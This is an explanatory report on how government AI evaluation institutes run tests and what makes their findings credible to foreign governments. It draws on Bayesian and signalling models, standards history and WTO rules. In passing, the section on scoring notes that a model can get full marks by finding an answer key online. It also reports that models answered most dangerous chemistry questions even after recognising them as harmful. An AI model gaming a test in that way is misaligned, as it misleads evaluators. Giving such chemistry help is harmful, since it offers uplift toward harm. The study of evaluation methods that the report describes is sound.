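# What makes AI safety evaluation bodies credible to foreign governments

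## The institutes that test AI models and the governments that read their results

An AI evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Britain opened the first public body for this work in November 2023, and governments on several continents have since set up others that run such tests or publish methods for them. These evaluation institutes work for their own governments first. Their results also matter to other governments, because developers sell the same few leading models almost everywhere and a government without its own laboratory has few other sources of information. Such a government must decide how much weight to give a test that another state's employees ran on a model its own officials may never have examined.

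### From access to report

Evaluators first need access to a model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough computing power can run them. Most of the strongest models are closed. An outsider can test a closed model through the public product, like any customer, or ask the developer for more, such as access before release or a version with some safeguards off. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information. When developers do grant further access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

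The evaluators then decide what they want to know and write or choose problems that test it. DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026, shows the work involved. Scale AI, an American company that builds tests for AI models, developed it with the US government's evaluation institute, which picked the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts assembled the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The aim was to measure "uplift", the help a model gives users beyond what they already know, on questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale keeps the questions out of circulation because a model trained on them would score well without being any more capable.

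A model's score can change with the wording of the prompt, the tools the model has and the time it is allowed. Evaluators call the effort to draw out a model's best performance "elicitation", but an official who wants to know what ordinary users will encounter needs a test with ordinary settings. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of what ten governments' evaluators agree on, recommends choosing the settings to fit the purpose of the test.

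Then the evaluators score the output. A computer can check some answers against a key. Others need a human or a second AI model to grade them, and each makes different kinds of mistakes. Evaluators also read transcripts of the model's work, because a model can get full marks by finding the answer key online instead of using the skill being tested. Scale scored about 30 models on DualChem. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. More surprisingly, models that recognised a question as potentially harmful still answered it in most cases. Scale's research lead, quoted in FedScoop, saw no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

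The last step is to write the report, which the institutes agree should describe each evaluation separately, giving its purpose, methods and uncertainties in enough detail for others to repeat the work. They have not agreed on how much detail is safe to publish.

A foreign official normally sees only this last document, not the earlier steps in which the evaluators agreed on the access terms, picked the tasks, fixed the settings and did the grading. A different choice at any of those steps could have produced a different number.

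### Tests, standards, regulations and conformity assessment

A test produces a finding, and a finding by itself obliges nobody to do anything. Cars make the difference plain. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars, runs the cars into walls and measures what happens to the dummies. That is a test. A published method that fixes the speed of the car and the position of the dummy, so that two laboratories get comparable numbers, is a standard: anyone may use it and nobody has to, unless a law adopts it. A law that bars the sale of cars whose dummies fare worse than some limit is a technical regulation. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a particular car meets the limit. (American usage muddies this, since the agency's binding rules go by the name Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards.)

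AI has tests, standards, regulations and conformity assessment too. DualChem is a test, and a score of 67% on it is neither a pass nor a fail until some authority sets a limit. NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to testing models on benchmarks, is voluntary and so counts as a standard. The European Union's AI Act is a regulation, and it also provides for conformity assessment of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants, before they go on the market.

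Most evaluation institutes limit their work to tests and methods. When one reports that a model gives dangerous help with chemistry, somebody else decides whether to restrict the model, and in other countries that decision belongs to their own governments.

### The institutes at the end of 2026

Nine countries and the European Union take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

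| Member | Body | Legal form and home ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Part of the industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| European Union | AI Office | Part of the European Commission, in its department for digital policy |
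| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Partnership of existing state bodies with no legal personality of its own, under the Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy and trade ministry |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute when the Network began | Government officials take part |
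| Korea | AI Safety Institute | Part of a state-funded electronics research institute, under the science ministry |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | Hosted by Nanyang Technological University, with backing from an agency of the digital ministry |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), renamed in autumn 2026 | Part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce |

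The British institute has the means to do all the steps itself. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before release. Britain's AI minister put its technical staff at over a hundred in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The institute's stated tasks include informing "allied governments", a narrower group than governments in general.

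The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary announced that it would become CAISI, and NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that CAISI would stay within NIST. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the older name, CAISI.

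NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the center's mandate. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads tests of American and "adversary" systems, including Chinese models. It is also charged with representing US interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign official would do well to know this when weighing the center's findings.

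The center is small for its workload. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research on how safely particular systems perform. It still publishes guidance on methods, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the center's draft practices for measuring uplift. A foreign reader can therefore now learn more about the test methods CAISI recommends than about its latest results.

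The EU AI Office, unlike the British and American institutes, is a regulator. It enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Act gives it legal power to demand access to such a model and evaluate it, while the institutes have to ask for access. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, noted in 2024 that the office also had a unit dedicated to safety, which made it a natural partner for the institutes.

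### The Network and who is outside it

The Network goes back to a summit in Seoul, where leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) on 21 May 2024. They wanted their institutes' technical methods to be compatible and declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network. The ten countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

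The Network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Kenya joined although it had not signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy had signed but did not become separate members, and the European Commission represents the EU. The founding text, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as "technical organisations" and the Network as a forum. It lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The paragraph on each area contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has promised to share any particular result.

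Members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference, and dropped the word "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and Britain's role as the Network's coordinator. Officials said the change reflected a focus on the science of measurement. Measurement is a narrower subject than safety, and probably easier for governments to agree on when they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

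So far the members have mostly produced shared methods, along with some joint tests in which several institutes test the same models and compare results. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for third-party evaluators and covers choosing benchmarks, comparability, elicitation, and logging and debugging test runs.

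Membership in July 2026 was the same as at the launch. It included neither China nor India, no country in Latin America or the Middle East, and only Kenya from Africa. China and India both have bodies that could join. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, and a group of Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association a month later. China's absence is more awkward than India's because Chinese companies make many of the models being tested, yet no Chinese institute has helped to write the common testing methods. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them.

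There are proposals for a new international body with wider membership, but as of December 2026 the Network is the main standing forum where government evaluators compare methods.

### Four degrees of acceptance

A foreign government can accept an institute's result to a greater or lesser degree, and it takes on more risk with each step up.

1. Its officials read the result. It joins whatever else is on the desk, and if it turns out to be wrong little is lost.
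2. The government cites the result, say in a policy paper or to justify a warning to hospitals. It has now put its own name beside the finding, though it can still withdraw the citation.
3. The government relies on the result instead of running a test. An error in the foreign laboratory becomes an error in its own policy, and it may have no means of noticing.
4. A law or treaty binds the government to the result, so that it must act on the finding or accept the certificate even when its own experts disagree.

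Cars have reached the fourth degree in much of the world. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a country that applies one of the agreement's technical regulations, such as one on brakes, must accept approvals that other participating countries grant under the same regulation. AI evaluation has no equivalent rule. The Network's founding text does not require members to accept any evaluation, and the common practices its members have published cover how to test but not whose results to accept.

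The third degree matters most in practice, and governments can easily reach it without meaning to. A ministry that reads a British report and then decides not to commission its own study has relied on the report, whether or not anyone recorded that decision. The second degree can mean less than it appears to, since a government may cite a foreign finding because it supports a policy already chosen.

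### Why most governments depend on other people's tests

The most obvious reason is money, since few finance ministries will match £66 million a year for one institute. The people who can do the work are also scarce, and they can earn more at the companies whose models they would be testing. Open-weight models make access easier because anyone can download them without permission, but a government still needs computers and staff to test them.

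For closed models, access is the harder constraint. A developer gains something from showing an unreleased model to the government of a large market or to an institute whose engineers find real faults. It gains much less from showing the model to every country that asks, and each additional laboratory increases the risk that secrets could leak. The EU can compel access under the AI Act, but most governments have neither a similar law nor a market of that size.

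Repeating another country's evaluation is also difficult because developers change their models constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. A ministry that checked every foreign finding itself could easily publish its results after the tested version had left the market.

This arrangement leaves a gap in local-language testing. Network members agree that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures, so a Kenyan ministry can learn little from an English test about how the same model handles a dangerous request in Swahili. INESIA, the French institute, advises evaluators with few resources to first identify the decision the test should inform, and to begin with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. A small government could follow that advice by taking the expensive findings on chemistry or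 cyberattacks from abroad and spending its own effort on the languages its citizens use, though it would still rely on a foreign institute for the findings with the highest stakes.

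## What credibility abroad means and how suspicion weakens a result

An institute can assess a model correctly and still fail to convince foreign ministries. Officials who ask whether they can "trust" an institute are often asking several questions at once, and resolving one may not help with the others.

### Accuracy, credibility, legitimacy, impartiality and independence

A finding is accurate if the model behaves as the report describes, and credible if readers have reason to believe that it does. An institute might correctly find that a rival country's model helps people break into hospital networks. If it published no transcripts, and its minister had spent the year urging other countries to drop the rival's software, hardly anyone abroad would have reason to believe the finding. An inaccurate finding can also be credible. A laboratory with a good record can miss that a model looked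 up the answer key, and readers will believe the inflated score.

Legitimacy is acceptance that a body has the right to make findings or decisions that affect others. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, put credibility first, beginning with peer review and rigorous vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries then questioned why the process included so few of their scientists and perspectives, an objection they could raise without doubting any of the physics.

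A body is impartial when its procedures favour no party with a stake in the result. A Japanese consumer safety association failed at this in 1986 when it adopted a ski standard at the request of Japan's young ski industry, giving as its reason that Japanese snow was different. Büthe and Mattli (2010) report in *Standards for global markets* that no foreign maker's skis met the specifications, and that the committee had kept foreign makers out of its meetings. The American and European governments started a trade dispute and got the standard withdrawn, but by then the season's sales were effectively over.

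Independence is freedom from direction by the home government, the funder or the developer under test. An institute inside a ministry can be impartial, testing every model with the same questions and settings, but it is not independent if the minister could suppress its report. An independent laboratory can still choose tests that favour the models its staff know best.

Cash and colleagues use different categories. They studied how scientific information reaches decision makers, in cases ranging from water management on the American Great Plains to fisheries in the North Atlantic, and concluded that information needs salience, credibility and legitimacy. Information is salient when it is relevant to a choice somebody faces. The Global Biodiversity Assessment lacked salience because the countries in the UN biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions its assessors asked, and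 they largely ignored the answers. In this scheme, information is credible when it seems scientifically adequate, and legitimate when the process behind it seems fair and unbiased. Legitimacy therefore includes much of what impartiality covers.

All three depend on who is judging. State officials may accept a geological survey's study of an aquifer because the survey employs the state's best geologists, while the landowners above the aquifer dismiss it because those geologists do not know the local conditions. Most readers cannot check the science, so they judge it "by proxy", looking at how the work was done, who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. They are also more likely to believe what others already believe. A health ministry reading a foreign chemistry evaluation may have only these signs to judge it by.

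Cash and colleagues also argue that each quality has a threshold, and that information that falls short on one will probably fail, however well it does on the others. The journal article that followed, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), recommends raising all three together. This is difficult because involving officials to make the research more relevant can make the science look political. The threshold claim also generalises from case studies, and nobody has located the thresholds, so an institute cannot use it to predict whether a particular report will meet them.

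One of their cases resembles that of an evaluation institute. The International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, at Columbia University in New York, had US government funding and provided El Niño forecasts to southern Africa, where it struggled as a foreign entity. A forecasting centre for the US-affiliated Pacific islands had more success. It met local managers regularly and used their rainfall and streamflow data in its products, though the islands' ties to the United States may also have helped. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* describes a similar remedy in a space agency's work abroad. Respected regional institutions hosted the programme's hubs, which gave it a legitimacy that good science alone would not have.

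### What suspicion does to a warning

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how much suspicion weakens a result. Suppose a government knows little about a model from country B and puts the chance that it is unsafe at 0.5. An institute in country A, B's rival, tests the model. An honest institute gets the answer right 90% of the time, whether the model is safe or not. An institute acting for its state reports "unsafe" every time. The government cannot tell which kind of institute this is, and puts the chance that the institute acts for its state at *q*.

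An unsafe model then draws an "unsafe" report with probability 0.9(1 − *q*) + *q*, and a safe model draws one with probability 0.1(1 − *q*) + *q*. Because the reader began at even odds, the new belief is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(model is unsafe, given an "unsafe" report) = (0.9 + 0.1*q*) / (1 + *q*)

Suppose institutes run 200 tests at *q* = 0.5, half of them on unsafe models. Honest institutes run 100 of the tests and issue 50 "unsafe" reports, of which 45 are right. Institutes acting for their states run the other 100 and issue 100 "unsafe" reports, of which 50 happen to be right. The reader sees 150 "unsafe" reports, of which 95, or about 63%, are right.

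| Chance that the tester acts for its state (*q*) | Belief that the model is unsafe after an "unsafe" report | Belief that the model is safe after a "safe" report | Share of reports that are "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 10% |

At *q* = 0.8, a warning raises the reader's belief only from 0.50 to 0.54. At *q* = 0.5, making the honest tester perfectly accurate would raise belief after a warning only from 0.63 to 0.67. Leaving accuracy at 90% and cutting *q* to 0.2 would raise it to 0.77. An institute in that position would therefore gain more abroad from showing that nobody directs its results than from improving its tests.

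A suspicious reader also grows more suspicious with each warning. An honest institute would report "unsafe" about half the time, and one acting for its state would always do so, so each new warning about a different model doubles the odds that the institute acts for its state. A reader who starts at *q* = 0.2 reaches 0.5 after two warnings and 0.67 after three, even though the institute may be honest and have tested three unsafe models in a row.

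### Findings against interest

The third column of the table is constant because an institute acting for its state never issues a "safe" report on a rival's model. Every such report therefore comes from an honest tester and is right 90% of the time. A safe model draws a "safe" report with probability 0.9(1 − *q*) and an unsafe one with probability 0.1(1 − *q*), so the factor (1 − *q*) cancels from their ratio. Greater suspicion makes these reports rarer but no less reliable, unless the reader is certain that the institute acts for its state, in which case no "safe" report should appear.

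If an institute controlled by its government would always clear that country's own models, suspicion of such control gives foreign officials no reason to discount a report that finds a serious fault in one. They therefore learn most about an institute's honesty from results its government did not want. CAISI's critical reports on Chinese models may be sound, but they cannot show that CAISI is honest, because a center under government control could have issued them too.

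A biased source can even be more useful than a neutral one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, took this idea from an earlier model of political advice and applied it to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way a neutral adviser cannot. Using the numbers above, suppose the institute is biased against the rival but does not lie. It runs the test twice, with independent errors, and clears the model only when both runs are clean. A safe model passes 81% of the time and an unsafe one 1% of the time, so a "safe" report is now right nearly 99% of the time. A warning becomes less reliable and is right about 84% of the time.

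There is some evidence that people do read this way. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that American newspapers' endorsements of presidential candidates moved readers less when they matched the paper's known leaning. The Brown Daily Herald (2008) reported that expected endorsements shifted less than 1% of voter preference, and surprising ones up to 3%. These effects on voters are small. Ministries have more at stake and more time to think, but they also have interests of their own, so the study supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size among governments.

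### When interests only partly differ

The Bayesian example has only two kinds of tester, honest and useless. Most institutes probably fall between these, sharing some but not all of a foreign reader's aims. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed advice from such a party. In their model, the adviser knows a number that the listener does not, and the two prefer somewhat different actions in response to it. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, the adviser reveals only a range that contains the number.

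A simple example shows why. Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The reader wants a response that matches the true risk, and the institute wants a response 0.1 higher. If the reader believed exact figures, the institute would add 0.1 to each. The reader would learn to subtract it, and the institute would add more, until the figures carried no information. The institute can still credibly report one of two broad categories, "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the reader responds with the midpoint, 0.15 or 0.65. An institute that finds a risk of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3. Truthfully reporting the lower category gets a response of 0.15, which is closer to 0.3 than the 0.65 it would get by exaggerating. If the institute wants a response that is higher than the reader's by 0.25 or more, none of its messages can be informative.

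A reader learns more from a report when the reader's interests are closer to the writer's, which gives allies a reason other than sentiment to believe each other's reports. It also suggests that a precise risk score from an institute with its own agenda may deserve no more weight than a rating of "high" or "low".

That result depends on the adviser being able to lie freely. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models that allow this with a second family, in which the listener can verify what the adviser discloses, so the adviser can hide information but not lie. Tests of open-weight AI models are closer to the second family because a doubtful government can rerun them, while tests of closed models are closer to the first.

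### Where the arithmetic misleads

"Safe" reports are immune from suspicion only if everyone knows which answer the home government wants, and often nobody does. A government might want a rival's model condemned to help its own companies, or cleared because a trade deal is close or an alarming result would strengthen calls for regulation at home. If a captive institute reports "safe" half the time, whatever it finds, then at *q* = 0.5 a "safe" report is right only 70% of the time, and so is an "unsafe" one. An official has to work out what the home government wanted before giving extra credit to a finding that goes against it, and a clever government has reason to keep that unclear.

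*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models an adviser with uncertain motives who earns belief by being reliable and may at some point find it worthwhile to use that reputation to deceive. In such models, the adviser usually builds trust first and then exploits it, which destroys trust thereafter (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024). So a state could let its institute publish several embarrassing but minor findings about home companies and save a false report for an important case. A good record is still evidence of credibility, but it is weakest when the stakes rise sharply.

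The example also leaves out selective publication. An institute can mislead without lying by publishing only the results its government likes, and a reader who sees three reports cannot know whether the institute ran three tests or thirty.

A warning can even backfire. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes how negative information can strengthen a good opinion of a candidate even when voters reason correctly. This cannot happen in the example above, where belief never drops below 0.5. It could happen if states mainly attacked rival models good enough to threaten their own companies, because an attack would then be evidence of the model's quality.

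A small government also has to choose whom to consult, and consulting both a friendly institute with modest means and a better-informed but more biased one is not always best. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) shows that as the informed adviser's bias grows, a leader may do best to drop the friendly adviser, because consulting both would make the informed one less truthful.

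### The argument that power decides

All of this assumes that governments read foreign findings to learn from them. An older view in international relations is that states accept the findings that suit them, and powerful states determine which others are accepted.

Common rules usually help everyone, but not equally. Krasner, in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), argued that states negotiating over radio, telephones and satellites mostly agreed that cooperation would benefit them. They disagreed about which of several efficient arrangements to adopt, because each favoured some states over others, and relative power decided the outcome. Similarly, a common electrical plug would remove a trade barrier, but many countries would have to replace every socket, and each would prefer that the others do it.

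The next premise is that market size decides who wins. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, who summarised the book *All Politics Is Global* in the online journal Cato Unbound (2007), holds that governments of large markets, then the United States and the European Union, write the rules that others follow. When these powers agree, the world gets an effective rule, and when they disagree it does not. They disagreed about genetically modified crops, and other countries split between the two sets of standards. (The EU likewise kept its ban on ractopamine, a drug for fattening livestock, after losing the vote on it in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body.)

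Powerful states can also move an issue to a different forum. According to Drezner, the Americans and Europeans created a private body, ICANN, to govern the internet when the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where weaker states could block action, looked like an awkward place to do it. After developing countries won an exception to drug patent rules at the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States signed bilateral trade deals with stricter terms.

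If all that is right, an evaluation institute's procedures have little effect on whether foreign governments accept its results. Governments that need American goodwill would accept American tests, governments that depend on cheap Chinese models would find fault with those tests, and a state that dislikes a neutral body's verdict would set up another body.

Drezner's evidence is stronger than a list of convenient anecdotes, because two of the book's four main cases were ones in which campaigners had claimed victories over states, which made them hard tests for the theory. Four cases still leave room for argument, and Ann Florini, replying in Cato Unbound, thought Drezner badly overstated a useful point. In a later contribution there, Drezner conceded that competition between forums might push each organisation to perform better to attract adherents. Procedure would matter a good deal in that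 kind of competition.

The larger difficulty is that adopting a rule is different from relying on a finding. A country can adopt a plug standard to help its exports without accepting any factual claim about plugs. But if it relies on a false report about how much a model helps with cyberattacks, it leaves its own hospitals exposed, whoever wrote the report. Power may well explain which findings governments cite, but it is less likely to explain which ones they rely on when a mistake would hurt them.

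### What the record of standard-setting suggests

Büthe and Mattli tested the power view on international product standards, a field that should favour it. Two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce most of these standards. The United States and Europe are about equally powerful, so if power decided outcomes, their firms should do about equally well. In 2001 and 2002, Büthe and Mattli surveyed firms in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, and got 1,385 usable responses.

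Large majorities of both European and American firms expected standard-setting to keep moving to the international level. But 93% of European firms thought it *should* happen there first and foremost, compared with 52% of American firms. The American firms had some reason to be less enthusiastic, because initial proposals for new standards differed from their existing practice significantly more often than from that of European firms.

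Büthe and Mattli attribute the gap to how Europe and the United States organise standard-setting at home. ISO and IEC work through national members and settle the basics of a standard early, which favours firms that hear of a proposal in time and countries that present a single position. European countries usually have one national standards body that tells firms about proposals and settles a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing bodies that treat this information as a commercial asset. By the public enquiry stage, the last chance to change a draft, 83% of European firms typically knew about it, compared with just under 70% of American firms. American firms did not make up for this by turning to their government. Only 0.2% said they often asked the Department of Commerce to act for them.

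Their later work, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), reports that the advantage is reversed in accounting, where American institutions fit the international body better and American interests tend to prevail. Overall power does not easily explain why each of the two powers wins in only one of these fields.

This seriously weakens the cruder form of the sceptical case, but it offers little support for the view that good procedure produces neutrality. ISO and IEC had consensus rules and formal openness, yet one side still had an advantage, more or less by historical accident. Büthe and Mattli themselves insist that standard-setting is political and that influence in it is unequal. The survey also relied on firms' accounts of their own experience and compared only rich countries. Poorer countries often cannot pay for the travel and staff time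 that influence requires.

Sceptics can reply that powerful states that keep losing may build rival institutions, as Mattli and Büthe (2003) acknowledge in *Setting International Standards*. But a theory that counts both staying in an institution and leaving it as signs of power is hard to refute, so useful evidence has to come from cases where the two views predict different things.

One such case would be an institute that changes its procedures while its country's trade and alliances stay the same. If it opened its test logs to outside reviewers and governments that had ignored it began to rely on its results, the change in procedure would have made the difference. If the same governments went on citing the same convenient findings, that would support the sceptics. Another case would be a government that receives the same unwelcome result from two institutes, only one of which has strong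 safeguards against interference. The government would reject both results if the power view is right, but would at least hesitate to reject the one from the safeguarded institute if the procedural view is right. In either case, researchers would need to look at what ministries did, such as cancelling a test of their own or changing what they buy, because citing a result takes so little effort.

The Network is a poor place to look for this evidence because most of its members are allies or close partners of the United States. If they accept one another's findings, either theory could explain it. The responses of India and Brazil, which are outside the Network, would be more informative, since neither has an obvious reason to accept American or Chinese claims without checking them.

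## The WTO's six principles for international standards

In November 2000, the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed on six principles for writing international standards: transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and the development dimension. These principles are probably the closest thing governments, including those of India and Brazil, have to a written agreement on what makes an international procedure fair. However, the members had goods like tinned fish and electrical plugs in mind, and the principles do not bind AI evaluation institutes.

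### How a voluntary standard gains legal weight

If forty countries each write their own safety rule for phone chargers, a manufacturer may have to redesign and retest its charger forty times. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement) reduces this duplication by tying national regulations to international standards. Under Article 2.4, a government regulating a product must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, if those standards exist or are nearly finished. It may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, for example because of the country's climate.

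Under Article 2.5, the WTO presumes that a regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it pursues one of the aims listed in the Agreement and accords with a relevant international standard. A government that challenges the regulation has to prove otherwise. Article 5.4 sets a similar duty to Article 2.4, requiring governments to base their conformity assessment procedures on international guides and recommendations, with exceptions that include national security. A guide to testing AI models would fit more naturally under Article 5.4 than Article 2.4.

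Regulators everywhere may therefore have to justify ignoring a voluntary standard, so governments have a strong reason to care who wrote it and how.

The duty leaves governments some discretion. A regulation need not copy the standard word for word, although WTO case law requires a "very strong and very close relationship" between them. A government can also argue that it wants more protection than the standard offers. China did so when it required mobile phones to support its own wireless standard as well as the international one, saying the international standard was not secure enough.

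A larger gap is that the Agreement has no list of approved standards bodies. The WTO's sister agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health names three, among them the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex). Under the TBT Agreement, governments have to argue case by case about which bodies count. *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013) reviews the 364 trade concerns that governments had raised in the WTO's TBT Committee by November 2012. International standards came up in 129 of them, and delegates cited more than forty bodies. In about 90% of the 129, one government challenged another over its use of a standard or its failure to use one. Most of the challenged governments gave no clear response.

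### What each principle requires

The committee wrote the six principles partly to narrow such arguments. The full text of the principles is in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017).

Transparency means outsiders hear about a standard while they can still change it. The standards body should announce early that it plans to write one, explain the scope and reasons to its members, and supply drafts on request. It should give interested parties adequate time to comment in writing, and then take their comments into account. It should also regularly publish its work programme and promptly publish each finished standard. The decision does not set the length of the comment period, but national standards bodies that accept the Agreement's code of practice must allow at least 60 days.

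Under the openness principle, the relevant bodies of all WTO members should be able to join a standard-setting organization without discrimination and take part at every stage, from proposing new work to voting on the result. A small group that agrees on a text in private and then invites comments from around the world could meet much of the transparency principle but would not meet the openness principle.

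Under the principle of impartiality and consensus, the process must not favour any supplier, country or region, including in matters such as the price of documents and the right to turn the standard into a national one. The body also needs consensus procedures that try to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, though unanimity is not required.

The principle of effectiveness and relevance mostly concerns the content of standards, which should meet regulatory and market needs, keep up with the science and leave room for innovation. The standards body should also have a way to find and review obsolete standards. Where possible, a standard should specify performance rather than design. A standard for fire doors, for example, can state how many minutes a door must hold back flames without fixing the thickness of the steel. Similarly, an AI standard could state how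 a model must respond to a set of dangerous requests without prescribing a particular filter. Standards should also not favor one country's characteristics when other countries have different needs.

Coherence asks standards bodies to coordinate so that they do not duplicate or contradict one another's work.

Under the development dimension, standards bodies should find "tangible ways" to help developing countries take part, because a formally open process can still exclude countries that cannot afford to send anyone to meetings. The decision suggests technical assistance and training.

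Nobody enforces the six principles directly. *How does the regular work of WTO influence regional trade agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) points out that the principles address standards bodies, and that governments have no obligation to make those bodies follow them. Several bodies, including ISO and IEC, state that they comply, but the TBT Committee does not check whether they do.

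### Sardines and tuna

Two disputes before the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals on points of law, show how much these principles can matter. In the first, EC–Sardines (2002), Peru challenged a European regulation that allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru's fishermen catch a different species, *Sardinops sagax*. A Codex standard covered both species and 19 others, and allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines".

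The EU, then called the European Communities at the WTO, replied that a standard counts only if the international body adopted it by consensus, and that nobody had verified this for the Codex text. The WTO Appellate Body rejected the argument because of the treaty's wording. The TBT Agreement takes most of its vocabulary from a guide published by ISO and IEC, which includes consensus in its definition of a standard. The Agreement's definition leaves out consensus, and a note adds that the Agreement also covers documents "not based on consensus". The judges concluded that the drafters had omitted the requirement on purpose.

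Europe lost, and a document could now count as an international standard without proof that it was adopted by consensus, which is part of the third principle. But the ruling is narrower than it may look. The report of the meeting did not mention a vote, so there was no evidence that Codex had adopted this standard over anyone's objection. The judges also stressed that standards bodies remain free to require consensus in their own rules.

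At that time the six principles had little legal force, and the panel that first heard the sardines case called them a "policy statement of preference". That changed with US–Tuna II (2012). Mexico had challenged the American conditions for labelling tuna "dolphin-safe", arguing that the United States should have based them on the definition in the Agreement on the International Dolphin Conservation Program (AIDCP), a treaty on tuna fishing in the eastern tropical Pacific. A panel accepted that the AIDCP was an international standards body. The United States appealed and argued that countries could join it only by invitation.

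The WTO Appellate Body agreed with the United States. It held that the 2000 decision counts as a "subsequent agreement" on the meaning of the TBT Agreement, because every WTO member sits on the committee and the committee adopted the decision by consensus. It could therefore use the decision's principles to interpret the treaty's requirement that an international body be "open". The judges concluded from these principles that a body must be open at every stage of a standard's development, and that rules which disadvantage some countries, even if only in practice, count against considering it open.

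An invitation is not always fatal. If it follows automatically once a country expresses interest, it is a formality and the body may still be open. But the AIDCP's members had to agree on each invitation by consensus, so any one of them could keep an applicant out. Mexico pointed out that no other country had asked to join, and this did not save its case. (The United States still lost the wider dispute, because the judges found that its labelling rules discriminated against Mexican tuna.)

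The judges also set out a second requirement, that a body must have "recognized activities in standardization", but they did not need to apply it. Standard-setting need not be the body's main work, and a single standard can be enough. However, recognition by only the countries that wrote the standard may not be enough, because the resulting duties fall on every WTO member. Recognition is easier to show when more countries take part and when the body follows the six principles more closely.

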